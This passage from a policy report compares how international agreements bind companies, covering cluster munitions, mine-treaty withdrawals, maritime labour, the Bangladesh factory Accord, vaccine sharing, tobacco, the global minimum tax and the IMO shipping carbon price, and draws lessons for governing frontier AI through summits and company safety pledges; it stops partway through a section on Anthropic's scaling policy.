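The Convention on Cluster Munitions does not bind American companies, but on 30 August 2016 Textron, the last US manufacturer of these weapons, announced that it would end production by March 2017. Campaigners often cite this as proof that stigma can influence companies even when the law doesn't apply to them.

Textron itself gave a narrower explanation in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, blaming "reduced orders" and the difficulty of getting approval from the executive branch and Congress in the "current political environment" (quoted in Abramson and Jensen, 2016, *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*).

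The US government had budgeted no money for new cluster munitions since 2007, the year before the convention existed, and Textron was producing them for foreign buyers such as India, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. US policy allowed exports only of cluster munitions with a failure rate below 1%, and Textron's was the only one the government claimed met that standard. But after a Saudi-led coalition began bombing Yemen in 2015, Human Rights Watch researchers found several cases in which Textron's submunitions had failed to disperse or detonate. In May 2016 the press reported that the Obama administration had suspended cluster munition transfers to Saudi Arabia. In June the House of Representatives came within 12 votes of adding a similar ban to a spending bill.

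So the immediate cause was the loss of an export market because of decisions in Washington. The stigma probably contributed to those decisions, since campaigners had spent more than a decade teaching politicians how unexploded bomblets harm children. But the evidence does not show how much was due to the treaty and how much to the pictures from Yemen.

Investors were under pressure as well. The Dutch peace group PAX published lists of banks and funds with money in cluster-bomb makers, and several treaty members had made such investments illegal. Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* gives PAX's count for 2016: 49 financial institutions with about $12.4 billion tied to Textron. The campaign cites this as a measure of the pressure, but it also means that 49 institutions still had money tied to Textron eight years after the convention. Textron also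 made helicopters and business jets, and it could give up a bomb with few orders at little cost.

Other American companies also moved away from cluster bombs. Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production* names Orbital ATK alongside Textron. Northrop Grumman, which had since bought Orbital ATK, distanced itself from the weapons in January 2021. Human Rights Watch (2021) took this as a sign that the company now cared more about avoiding the label of cluster-bomb producer than about keeping the business.

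Stigma drove American firms to stop making cluster munitions, but no law required them to stay out. The US government has taken no step to prohibit production since Textron left, according to the Monitor's profile of the United States, and several research programmes there may lead to weapons that the convention would ban. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, but The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports new Israeli production and a three-year contract to supply the United States.

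#### Five countries leave

In the summer of 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. A withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the country is then in an armed conflict (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. In March 2025 Lithuania had already become the first member to leave the cluster munitions convention.

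All five are near Russia, which never joined either treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. The departing governments cited the "security situation in our region", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Ukraine cannot lawfully leave while it is fighting, so it has announced that it is "suspending" the treaty, although the treaty doesn't allow that either.

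The exits are leading to new mine production. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, starting in 2026, and Polish officials have talked of exporting them to allies. Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. The two countries' planned mines equal nearly 30% of the number that treaty members destroyed over a quarter of a century. One letter and a six-month wait were enough to take Polish arms companies from facing criminal penalties for making a mine to having a government order for millions.

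The treaty still has 162 members because Lebanon joined during a conflict of its own. The countries that left gave notice and reasons, when they could have broken the rules in secret. Finnemore and Sikkink would probably count this as evidence that the norm still exists. Campaigners can take some comfort from that, but a norm does not protect people from mines if governments can abandon it by giving reasons. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, though much of the increase came from Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty.

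The Mine Ban Treaty had this weakness from the beginning. Barrett's model predicts that a treaty will hold only if members would be worse off leaving than staying, and the only penalty for leaving this one is criticism. A country with peaceful neighbours gives up almost nothing by being a member, but Finland has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia. It joined only in 2012, destroyed over a million mines, and is now buying about as many to replace them.

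Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, applies the case to AI. In October 2026, nine days after a Finnish officer confirmed the planned purchase, President Alexander Stubb was co-hosting a meeting of leaders on keeping frontier AI under human control. Stubb had justified leaving the mine ban by pointing to a dangerous neighbour that never joined it. Zaghloul argues that an AI agreement faces a similar problem, since other countries develop the most advanced models. A government that believes its rival is building a decisive technology has the same reason to leave an agreement as Finland had, and would probably feel it more strongly than it would over mines.

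Checking compliance would also be harder with AI. *Landmine Monitor* works partly because mines leave craters, casualties or fragments that researchers can photograph. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of security agreements, concludes that AI agreements will need robust verification, perhaps including on-site inspections and access to code and data centres, which campaigners can't carry out as outsiders. Stigma might also work less well against AI developers, because a frontier model is its developer's main product and most customers are glad to have it.

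### Ships

A cargo ship can belong to a Greek owner, carry a Filipino crew and fly the flag of Liberia. The flag state, where the ship is registered, has the main legal authority over conditions on board. Owners can choose the flag, so a strict government risks losing ships to a lax one. The same sort of competition makes governments hesitate to regulate AI developers, although a developer would have to move its staff, while a shipowner can change flags with some paperwork.

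The Maritime Labour Convention, which the ILO adopted in February 2006, lets the countries where ships dock enforce its rules, so enforcement does not depend only on the country where a ship is registered. The convention began in 2001, when shipowners' and seafarers' organizations agreed that the ILO's several dozen older maritime instruments should be combined into one. Governments then negotiated the text with both groups. The vote was 314 in favour and none against, with four abstentions. Shipowners supported the convention largely because honest owners were competing with others who left crews unpaid.

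Under the convention, seafarers are entitled to a written contract, monthly pay, at least ten hours of rest in any 24, decent food, medical care and a paid journey home. Shipowners become bound to provide these through several steps.

1. The flag state writes the requirements into its own law and inspects its ships.
2. A ship of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages carries a certificate and a declaration of how the owner complies.
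3. When the ship calls at a foreign port in a member state, an officer there can ask for the papers. If they are missing or look false, or if a member of the crew complains, the officer can inspect the ship itself.
4. If conditions are plainly dangerous, or the breach is serious or repeated, the officer can hold the ship in port until the owner fixes the problem or agrees a plan to do so.

Detention is a strong penalty because an idle cargo ship can cost its owner tens of thousands of dollars a day. Port authorities can detain a ship without a court case, wherever its owner is based. In the convention's first year, authorities in Europe and the North Atlantic detained 113 ships over labour conditions.

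The convention also requires members to ensure that ships from non-member states get no more favourable treatment than ships from member states. An owner who moves to a non-member's flag therefore gains no advantage in a member's port, and the ship is more likely to face a full inspection there because it has no certificate. The United States has never ratified the convention, but its Coast Guard helps to apply the rules by issuing a statement of voluntary compliance to American ships whose owners want one to avoid trouble abroad.

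This is the kind of trade measure that Barrett thought could tip a treaty towards full membership. It places little burden on members, who only have to treat every ship alike and do not have to turn away cargo. Equal treatment is also easier to defend than a sanction.

The convention needed 30 ratifications from countries with at least 33% of the world's gross tonnage. Liberia, Panama, the Bahamas and the Marshall Islands were among the earliest to ratify, and the tonnage condition was met by 2009. Shipowners had often used these countries' registers to escape stricter rules, but the countries had good reason to join early, since it is hard to attract shipowners to a flag whose ships keep getting held up in port. The thirtieth ratification did not come until August 2012, and the convention took effect a year later, seven and a half years after the vote.

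Inspection has limits. An officer who spends a few hours aboard can check the lifeboats and the payroll but may miss falsified records of hours worked. Owners who run out of money still abandon crews, and the International Transport Workers' Federation counted more than 3,000 abandoned seafarers in 2024. Governments have broken the rules too. During the Covid-19 pandemic they closed their borders to crew changes, even though their port officers can detain a ship for keeping its crew too long. At the worst point, about 400,000 seafarers were stuck on board after their contracts had ended.

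For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to a port is the customer's country, but inspection there would be harder. A ship has to enter the harbour, where an inspector can board it, whereas a model can serve a customer in Lisbon from a data centre in Texas. The Portuguese inspector would have to rely on documents, tests from outside, or an invitation. The rule on non-members is much easier to apply to AI, because a market-access law also covers companies whose home governments have refused to join any agreement.

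### Clothing factories

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 people, most of them making clothes for foreign brands. Inspectors working for brands had visited factories in the building without catching the structural danger. Bangladesh had building rules and labour laws but little capacity to enforce them, and the brands' home governments had no laws covering the safety of a supplier's building.

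Within a month, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, had signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with several dozen clothing companies. More than 200 companies eventually joined. The Accord was a contract, so no parliament had to ratify it, and it bound each company from the day that company signed.

The Accord employed its own engineers, who inspected about 1,600 factories for structural, electrical and fire hazards and published what they found. Each brand had to make its suppliers carry out the repairs, help ensure the suppliers could afford them, and stop buying from any that refused. The brands paid for the inspections according to how much they bought, up to $500,000 a year each. Unions and companies had the same number of seats on the steering committee, which had a neutral chair from the ILO.

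The arbitration clause set the Accord apart from earlier codes. If the committee could not settle a complaint, either side could take it to an arbitrator, and courts in most countries would enforce the award under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty on arbitration. In 2016 the two union federations used the clause against two brands, whose names remained confidential. They claimed the brands had failed to make suppliers fix hazards on time and had not helped enough with the cost. A tribunal at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague ruled in 2017 that it could hear the cases, and both brands then settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories.

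The tribunal never decided whether either brand had broken the contract, so there is no ruling on what the Accord's vaguer duties required. But two unions had obtained a seven-figure payment from a multinational for dangers in buildings it did not own, in a country where it was not based. By 2019 the Accord's engineers reported that factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections.

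The arrangement depended on the government of Bangladesh, which was not a party to it. Factory owners and officials there disliked that a foreign body could cut off suppliers. After a long court case, a local council of owners, brands and unions took over the inspections in 2020. The brands and unions signed a new international agreement in 2021, which kept arbitration and later expanded to Pakistan.

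Gap and Walmart refused to sign the original Accord, mainly because they feared lawsuits in American courts. They and other US retailers formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. The Alliance also inspected factories and could drop suppliers, but no union was a party to it, so no union could take a member company to arbitration.

#### A trial of safety committees

The best evidence on whether buyers can enforce the law comes from the Alliance, the Accord's rival. After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh required factories with at least 50 workers to set up safety committees of managers and workers. But only 210 of the 1,549 factories under government supervision had formed one by mid-2017, according to J-PAL's *Foreign multinational enforcement of local workplace safety laws in Bangladesh*.

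Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, worked with the Alliance's 29 buyers to test what would happen if they insisted. From 84 supplier factories with nearly 92,000 workers in total, Boudreau randomly chose 41 to receive the enforcement programme in 2017, while the other 43 waited until the study was over. The programme was some training, then six months of close monitoring through compulsory reports, phone calls and visits. The Alliance already introduced its programmes in stages, so the factories did not know they were in an experiment.

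Boudreau combined several measures of compliance into one index and found that the programme raised it by 0.22 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. One of the committee's duties was to carry out a risk assessment. Towards the end of the programme, 56% of the monitored factories had done this, compared with 15% of the others.

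Injuries are hard to measure because a better committee may encourage workers to report more of them. Boudreau therefore used three measures that depend on reporting to different degrees.

| Measure | Dependence on reporting | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Physical safety and awareness, mostly from an independent checklist | Least | Up 0.16 standard deviations |
| Share of workers visiting the factory clinic (62 factories) | Some | Down 15–16% |
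| Injuries in the factory's official register | Most | Up slightly, mostly minor injuries |

Boudreau interprets the rows together as showing that safety really improved and record-keeping became more honest, which seems the most natural interpretation. Wages and employment did not fall, and the estimates rule out a productivity loss of more than about 3.4%.

The gains went mostly to well-managed factories. J-PAL reports that compliance rose by 0.42 standard deviations in those factories and by 0.12 in poorly managed ones. In the poorly managed factories, safety did not improve and workers became less satisfied with their jobs, possibly because the programme had raised expectations that the factories could not meet.

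The effect on compliance was still present four or five months later. The monitored factories were still ahead on physical safety, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. One possible reason is that the other factories knew they would be monitored later and had started to prepare.

The trial can't show whether the committees prevented deaths, because deaths are too rare to measure an effect in 84 factories over less than a year. The Alliance also helped pay for the research, though Boudreau notes that no sponsor had a right to review or block the paper. Both groups of factories supplied Alliance members, so the experiment compares enforcement by buyers with less enforcement by the same buyers. It does not test the Accord, or whether a union's power to go to arbitration would have made the buyers push harder.

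The Accord would be hard to copy for AI developers because many of their customers have less bargaining power than the brands had. The brands were large customers of small suppliers that depended on their orders, whereas a hospital or bank that buys access to a frontier model is usually the weaker party and may have only a few alternatives. A government with a big procurement budget, or a large group of business customers acting together, could more easily insist on inspections. Developers' own employees could also bargain for such terms, but few belong to a union.

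### Flu vaccines

Companies that make flu vaccines need samples of the latest viruses. National laboratories collect these samples and share them through a network that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus. It objected that foreign companies used them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Wealthy countries needed the samples for their own protection, which gave Indonesia unusual bargaining power for a middle-income country.

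The result was the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which the WHO's member states adopted in 2011. The framework is not a treaty and puts no legal duty on companies by itself. Their duties come from a standard contract, which a manufacturer must sign with the WHO to get samples of viruses with pandemic potential from the network. The manufacturer must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating about a tenth of the vaccine it produces in a pandemic or setting aside a similar share at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay about $28 million a year between them towards preparing for a pandemic. The contract provides for arbitration of disputes.

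A company signs because it needs the sample, regardless of where it is based or what its home government thinks. But a manufacturer that can make what it needs from a published genetic sequence may never need the sample. The framework also covers only influenza, so it secured no vaccines against Covid-19.

A contract with a company also does not bind the government of the country where its factory is. In March 2021 Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia under EU export rules, and India soon held back exports while its own outbreak grew. A vaccine maker could intend to keep its promise to the WHO and still be legally barred from exporting the doses.

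An AI version would need a coalition to control something that developers cannot do without. Advanced chips and the machines that make them are the obvious candidates, because companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan are essential to producing them. Model weights and published methods, like genetic sequences, would be a poor basis for a contract because anyone who already has a copy has no need to sign.

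### Tobacco

Shipowners helped write the rules for ships, and brands helped run the Accord, but the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control limits the tobacco industry's role. The treaty took effect in 2005 and has 183 parties. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 describe a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between those interests and public health. They advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary and in public, to refuse partnerships and voluntary codes, and to keep industry employees out of the bodies that set policy.

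The United States signed the convention in 2004 but has never ratified it. Smaller countries have found it useful in court. Uruguay, a country of about three and a half million people, required health warnings on 80% of each cigarette packet. Philip Morris, whose annual sales were larger than Uruguay's economy, brought a claim under an investment treaty. Uruguay won in 2016 and kept its rule. The tribunal relied partly on the convention as evidence that the measures had a sound public health basis.

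It would be hard to shut AI developers out to the same extent. A health ministry can learn what smoking does from doctors and death certificates, without the manufacturers' help, but AI regulators depend on developers for much of their evidence. Governments could still require developers to hand over evidence while keeping them off the committees that decide what to do with it.

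## From 2021: how United States opposition changed agreed rules on company tax and shipping emissions

The rules on bribery, ozone and bank capital spread partly because the United States wanted them to. Since January 2025 it has opposed a minimum tax on multinational companies and a price on ships' emissions, both of which most other governments had accepted. American officials threatened to retaliate against countries that applied or supported these rules, bargained for an exemption from the tax, and helped to delay the decision on shipping.

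### A 15% minimum tax

In October 2021 more than 130 governments agreed, in talks run by the OECD, that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The tax covers groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, according to Moody's *Understanding Pillar Two*. Each government passes the tax into national law from a common model, without a treaty requiring it, much as bank supervisors did with the Basel capital accord. The Biden administration supported the deal, but Congress never passed the tax.

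Countries had long competed for companies by offering low taxes, so the plan had to work even if some governments stayed out. It therefore gave several countries in turn a claim to any missing tax. Suppose an American group called Calder earns $100 million in a tax haven called Isla and pays $5 million in tax there. That is a rate of 5%, ten points below the 15% minimum, so $10 million is missing.

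1. Isla can collect the $10 million itself through a local top-up tax.
2. If Isla doesn't, the parent company's home country can. For Calder that is the United States.
3. If the United States doesn't either, other countries can collect the money from Calder's subsidiaries there, in proportion to the staff and physical assets in each. If France has 60% of both and Germany has 40%, France gets $6 million and Germany $4 million.

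(The real rules first subtract an allowance for payroll and physical assets in Isla.)

The third step is the backstop, officially called the undertaxed profits rule. Under this rule, a government can't save Calder money by staying out, because Calder pays the $10 million anyway and the government's choice only affects which treasury gets it.

The backstop also applied to profits made in the United States, where the federal rate is 21% but tax credits can reduce the rate a company pays to well below that. If Calder earned $1 billion at home and paid 12% tax on it, its French and German subsidiaries could owe another $30 million on those profits. Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* reports that the United States regarded this as an extraterritorial tax. The United States had a point, because Congress had chosen to grant the credits and the foreign taxes would have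 cancelled part of their benefit. But France can decide how to tax companies in France, and without a backstop any country could undermine the agreement by refusing to join.

#### The exemption

On its first day in office, the Trump administration withdrew from the project, but other countries could still use the backstop against American companies. In May 2025 Congress took up a proposal known as section 899. It would have put extra US tax on certain payments to people and companies connected with countries that had "unfair foreign taxes", a term that covered the backstop.

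In June the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies that includes the United States, reached an understanding that American corporate groups would be exempt from the second and third steps and that the administration would ask Congress to drop section 899. Congress dropped it. Many of the other governments in the OECD talks complained that the concession undermined the whole idea and put their own companies at a disadvantage, but they accepted it in a package the OECD published on 5 January 2026.

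The exemption is formally open to any country. According to Weil, Gotshal & Manges' *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement On Pillar Two "Side-By-Side" Package* (2026), the parent company's home country must effectively ensure a minimum level of tax on both domestic and foreign profits and give companies credit for local top-up taxes paid abroad. When the package came out, the OECD had recognized only the United States as meeting these conditions.

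#### Why the backstop did not hold

The backstop was meant to make staying out of the tax more expensive than joining, as the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty did. It relied on outsiders giving in, but the United States found a way to make the backstop expensive for the countries that used it.

In the example, France stood to collect $6 million from Calder. If French companies and investors received $1 billion a year in payments covered by section 899, an extra tax of five percentage points would have cost them $50 million. Each country that used the backstop would also have faced the full retaliation, while the money from it would have been shared among many countries. Barrett and Dannenberg raised roughly this objection to the climate club, whose design assumed that outsiders would not retaliate.

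Isla could never have made such a threat, because too few foreigners earn money there. The threat did the United States very little harm because Congress never had to carry it out. Section 899 might well have driven foreign investors away, so Congress could have backed down, but the other six governments chose not to test whether it would.

Much of the tax still applies. The exemption leaves local top-up taxes in place, so Isla can still collect its $10 million. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* notes that American groups must still gather the data and file the returns. Groups with parent companies outside the United States remain subject to all three steps.

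But Isla now has less reason to collect. Before the exemption, another country would have taken the money if Isla did not, so a local top-up tax did not make Isla less attractive to business. Now Isla might attract American groups by not charging them the tax. It could also try to charge only companies that another country would otherwise tax. The OECD appears to have anticipated this. Under guidance described in Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026), taxes restricted in this way generally won't count towards a company's 15%. The same package sets up peer reviews of national laws, which governments had previously assessed for themselves.

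### A price on ships' emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, planned to add its scheme to an existing treaty on pollution from ships. The relevant part of the treaty has 108 parties, covering 97% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage (IMO, 2025). Amendments take effect 16 months after adoption unless enough parties object, so the scheme would have avoided the years-long wait for ratifications that the seafarers' convention faced.

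The scheme requires ships over 5,000 gross tonnage to reduce the greenhouse gases that their fuel produces per unit of energy, and it sets two targets for the reduction.

| | Cut required in 2028 | Cut required in 2035 | Price per tonne for missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier target | 4% | 30% | $380 |
| Harder target | 17% | 43% | $100 |

A ship that misses both targets pays $380 for each tonne above the easier one and $100 for each tonne between the two. A ship that beats the harder target can sell its surplus to others.

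For 2028, a ship that emits 100,000 tonnes a year on ordinary fuel would have owed $1.52 million for the first 4,000 tonnes and $1.3 million for the next 13,000. The total of $2.82 million is about $28 for every tonne emitted. Pacific island states wanted a flat levy of at least $150 a tonne, which would have cost the same ship at least $15 million. The International Chamber of Shipping, a trade body whose members own most of the world's commercial ships, suggested $20 a tonne, or $2 million. The agreed price therefore started close to the industry's figure, although the tightening targets would have raised it each year.

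*Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025) reports that more than 60 countries had supported a flat levy and may have had enough votes to pass it. Negotiators dropped the levy to seek wider agreement and turned to a compromise from Singapore. China and Brazil, which had opposed the levy, accepted the compromise. Saudi Arabia did not, and in April 2025 it called a vote, which it lost by 63 to 16. Pacific states were among those that abstained, because they wanted a stronger measure. The United States had left the talks before the vote.

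#### What each side argued

In *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues (2025) called the scheme a tax on Americans by an "unaccountable UN organization". They argued that it would require expensive fuels that were not available worldwide, benefit China, and exclude liquefied natural gas and biofuels, in which American industry leads.

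The sovereignty argument deserves to be taken seriously because Congress would have had no vote on the charge and the money would have gone to an international fund. Researchers at University College London estimated that the charge would raise $11–12 billion a year at first. Refusing to take part would not have helped the United States much, because ships from countries outside the scheme would still have had to meet its rules in members' ports.

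The officials were also right that the scheme would have a cost. UN Trade and Development, which studied the options for the IMO, expected all of them to raise shipping costs and slightly reduce world output. But the officials also claimed in their statement that even small vessels would owe millions of dollars. At 2028 prices, a ship would have to emit about 35,000 tonnes a year to owe one million. Some observers feared that the scheme would allow too much use of natural gas, which was the opposite of the American complaint.

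The oil producers asked for a framework without penalties, decided by consensus, with timelines that took account of the available fuels, according to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Supporters answered that shipowners would not order cleaner ships until they knew the rules. Island states also needed the fund, which would help poorer countries pay for the change.

Large container shipping lines generally favoured a global rule, while some of the biggest tanker companies had "grave concerns", as Shakil and Baertlein (2025) reported in *US Threatens Visa Curbs, Sanctions For Nations That Back IMO Emissions Plan*.

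#### Threats and a vote to wait

In their August statement, Rubio and colleagues warned other IMO members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate". A second statement, issued in October about a week before the expected vote, listed visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions. *US bid to derail IMO net zero agreement*, in Lloyd's List, reported on leaked documents that appeared to show the United States tying trade deals to votes against the scheme.

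What American officials said in private is disputed. Nine diplomats described the pressure to Friedman, Bearak and Smialek in *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*. One Asian ambassador reportedly heard that his country's sailors would no longer be allowed ashore in American ports, and Caribbean diplomats reportedly heard that they could be barred from the United States. The White House and the State Department denied that anyone had made personal threats but acknowledged derailing the deal. The diplomats were anonymous, so outsiders can't check their accounts. E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* reports similar accounts from eight Europeans, some of whom may be among the nine diplomats.

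On 17 October 2025 Singapore proposed postponing the decision for a year, and Saudi Arabia called a vote on the proposal. The motion passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO's MEPC Meeting Votes to Delay Adoption of Net-Zero Framework*.

Those 57 governments had not necessarily turned against the scheme. The country that proposed the motion had also proposed the compromise on which the scheme was based, and a government could support the motion without reversing its April vote. Delay was also easier to pass, because it needed a simple majority while adoption needed two-thirds. If four of the 57 had voted against the motion, the result would have been a tie. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said he had personally spoken to officials in about 20 countries.

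#### The talks in 2026

In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to abandon the scheme. At the spring session, which ended on 1 May, delegates kept it as the main text but agreed to consider alternatives, and both sides claimed success. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reported that by September observers thought at least two-thirds of states supported a central pricing system. If they were right, supporters had about enough votes to adopt something like the scheme.

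In November, a working group failed to agree on a text, and several delegations raised the new objection that the pollution treaty did not allow compulsory payments. The IMO had reserved 4 December for a special session that could adopt the scheme, but on 30 November it gave the day to the ordinary committee instead (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*, 2026). No vote took place, and the change pushed any adoption into 2027.

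The committee did approve an outline for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes a single target that would later split into two, with no figures for either. Under one option, based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, a company that missed its target could invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund. If the investment earned a return, missing the target could be profitable.

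States have not adopted the outline either. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says most states still supported the core of the original design. Talks resume in April 2027. Ships would now have to comply in 2030 at the earliest, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

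Shipowners don't currently pay a global price for emissions, but the EU charges for emissions on voyages to its ports and sets its own fuel standard, whatever flag a ship flies. After the first delay, the head of the ports' trade association predicted more regional rules of this kind (Schuler 2025, *Industry Voices Disappointment and Concern*). American shipowners might therefore have to follow several regional rules instead of one worldwide rule.

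### Retaliation, delay and exemption

Threats of retaliation work best on governments that need the United States more than they need the rule. The nine diplomats said that American officials spoke most harshly to small and poor countries. Pressing those countries made sense at the IMO, where Jamaica's vote counts as much as China's. But large economies also gave way in the tax case, and the United States has put similar pressure on the EU over its digital laws.

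Delay helps a rule's opponents only while the rule is still a draft. By 2025 many countries already had the minimum tax in their national laws, so stalling the OECD talks would not have stopped France from collecting it. The shipping scheme, by contrast, would have no legal force until the IMO adopted it. Its supporters also made delay easier by preferring consensus. They gave up the levy to get it, and in 2026 they again held back from forcing a vote. A large ship lasts about 25 years, so each year of delay leaves more oil-burning ships in service into the 2050s.

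An exemption is possible when a rule can treat companies differently according to their home country. The minimum tax could do this because every multinational group has a single parent company, which is hard to move. An exemption would have worked poorly for shipping because owners can change a ship's flag and might have switched to an exempt one. Frontier AI developers are more like the multinationals in this respect. The minimum tax still covers thousands of companies after exempting American groups, but an AI rule with the same exemption would miss OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

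## 2019–2026: AI principles, summits and company pledges

Up to early 2026, every international AI agreement that both the United States and China accepted was voluntary. Governments started with general principles in 2019, and in 2023 they began collecting specific promises from named companies. Companies kept those promises unevenly. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew probably its most demanding one, a pledge to pause if it could not make its models safe enough.

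### Principles and first promises

In May 2019 the OECD's members and six other countries adopted principles that AI systems should respect human rights and work safely, and that someone should be accountable for what they do. Few governments would object to that, and a month later the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. The OECD text is a recommendation, so it does not legally bind governments or companies. Its clearest effect on law is that the EU's AI Act defines an "AI system" in nearly the same words as the OECD does.

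In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments directly from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of dangers (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that no one created a way to monitor whether companies kept them.

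That autumn, the G7 published its Hiroshima code for developers of advanced AI, with 11 commitments on matters such as risk management and transparency. Unlike the White House list, it was not signed by individual companies. Britain then hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China, and the EU signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several leading developers also agreed to let governments test new models before release.

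### What companies promised in Seoul

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most demanding pledge so far, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed, and others joined later. The list in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, as well as Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among the sixteen.

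| | What companies promised | What they could decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | To define the point at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and to check how close each model is | Where to put that point, with advice from governments "as appropriate" |
| Publication | To publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to be open about how they apply it | What to withhold as dangerous or too sensitive commercially |
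| Halting | Not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | Whether the safeguards are good enough |

The last column matters a lot because companies can set different thresholds. Suppose two companies train equally dangerous models, but one has set a low threshold and the other a high one. The first has to stop while the second can continue, and both have kept their pledges. Shared thresholds would have closed this gap. In Seoul, 27 countries agreed to start developing some, but the declaration from the next summit contained none.

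### How well companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They looked for evidence in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each question. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team discussed the scores on which the two differed.

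The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Results also varied widely between questions.

| Question | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Does the company report what its models can do? | 16 |
| Does it share information with other companies? | 9 |
| Does it share non-public information with the government? | 2 |
| Does its red-teaming cover all the risks listed? | 2 |
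| Does it support efforts to help citizens understand AI? | 0 |

Of the eight areas, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. They scored second-lowest on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. They scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, partly because half the companies made no such models and passed automatically.

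A company could score low without having broken its word, because the companies had promised to publish evidence in only one commitment, on public reporting. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could also help a thief. But at least one company had published something on each of the three questions about weights, so the others could probably have said more. Some scores may also be too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its services prevents it from detecting some abuse. The study also can't show what the pledge changed. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but they might have done so anyway to advertise them.

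Checks on the Seoul promises have had similar results. By late 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, so the promise to publish had largely been kept. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the frameworks between 8% and 35% against risk-management practice in other dangerous industries. Most of them did not state what capabilities would make the company pause development, which left the promise to halt vague.

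There has been no one to settle disputes over whether a company kept its pledges. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and publishing safety details only weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and the Seoul text named no one who could rule on the dispute.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

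Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied safeguards to what a model could do. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. The company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

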